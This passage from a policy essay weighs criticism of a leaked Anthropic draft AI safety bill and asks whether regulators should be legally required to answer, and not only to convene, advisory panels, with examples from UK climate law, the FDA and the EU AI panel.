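These are serious arguments. Only a few states are likely to require audits, while a federal law would cover every large developer in the country. The fear of abuse is also plausible, given that the administration blocked Anthropic's models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on evaluators' access to information.

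#### Reasons against it

Bullock also thought it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary restrict models in an emergency, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Bullock warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits, in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Gujarat experiment supports him, though assigning and paying auditors centrally might matter more than licensing them.

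Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers could write and loosen their own safety criteria. An evaluator would then mostly check whether a company had kept promises the company itself could change.

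The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's position in June, when the company said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 20 October Anthropic had promised revisions. Depending on the wording, states might still be unable to require an evaluation. In early November the bill was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

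### Is a duty to answer worth more than a duty to convene?

A legal duty to respond to advice may change leaders' behaviour more than a duty to seek it, since they can consult a panel for show if they never have to answer it. British climate policy offers some support for this. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond each year to its independent Climate Change Committee, and to publish its reasons if it sets an emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice. Governments of different parties set the first six limits at the recommended level. However, the committee may have recommended limits that it expected ministers to accept, and governments were much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them.

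That committee, however, already existed by law and gave advice on a fixed schedule. The FDA's record shows that a regulator that can choose whether to consult its committees may come to do so much less often. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that committees change the FDA's decision on one in ten of the new drugs they discuss. They would change 5.9% of decisions on all new drugs at the 2011 referral rate, but only 0.6% at the 2021 rate. If a duty to respond to their advice doubled their influence, the 2021 figure would rise to 1.2%. The real loss was probably smaller than this calculation implies, because the FDA presumably still refers some of the hardest cases, but a duty to respond could not make up for such a large drop in referrals.

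A duty to answer could reduce consultation if asking remains optional. In the earlier example of a launch decision, the company's head would have consulted a panel in private but not one whose warnings became public. A duty to reply in public also makes unwelcome advice more damaging to the leader. The effect should disappear if the leader cannot avoid asking, or if the panel can speak uninvited, as the EU's can. For AI, a duty to answer should therefore come with a duty to consult. The easiest improvement to the EU's rules would be to make the AI Office publish its reasons for closing an alert, with secret details removed. It already has to reach a decision, so writing down the reasons would add little delay.

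Even together, the two duties have drawbacks. The EU set up its panel late, partly because the rules required an open call and a mix of nationalities. A panel that had to approve every model update would either delay useful products or start approving updates without examining them properly. Written reasons can become routine, as the FDA's did, or serve mainly as a defence in court, as Love argued of agencies' replies to comments. Requiring consultation only for a short list of decisions, such as the first release of a much more capable model, would limit the burden and give panel members time to read the evidence.

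The hardest problem is that the more force a panel's advice has, the more reason officials have to control the panel. Laws on insurance depended on the vaccine committee's recommendations, so Kennedy could not simply ignore the committee and replaced its members instead. A minister who had to follow an AI panel's advice or explain why not would be tempted to do the same. Fixed terms and an open call for members make this harder, and letting several bodies appoint members would too. The European Commission chooses all 60 experts on its AI panel itself, appoints the chair they recommend and can decline to renew any expert's term after two years.
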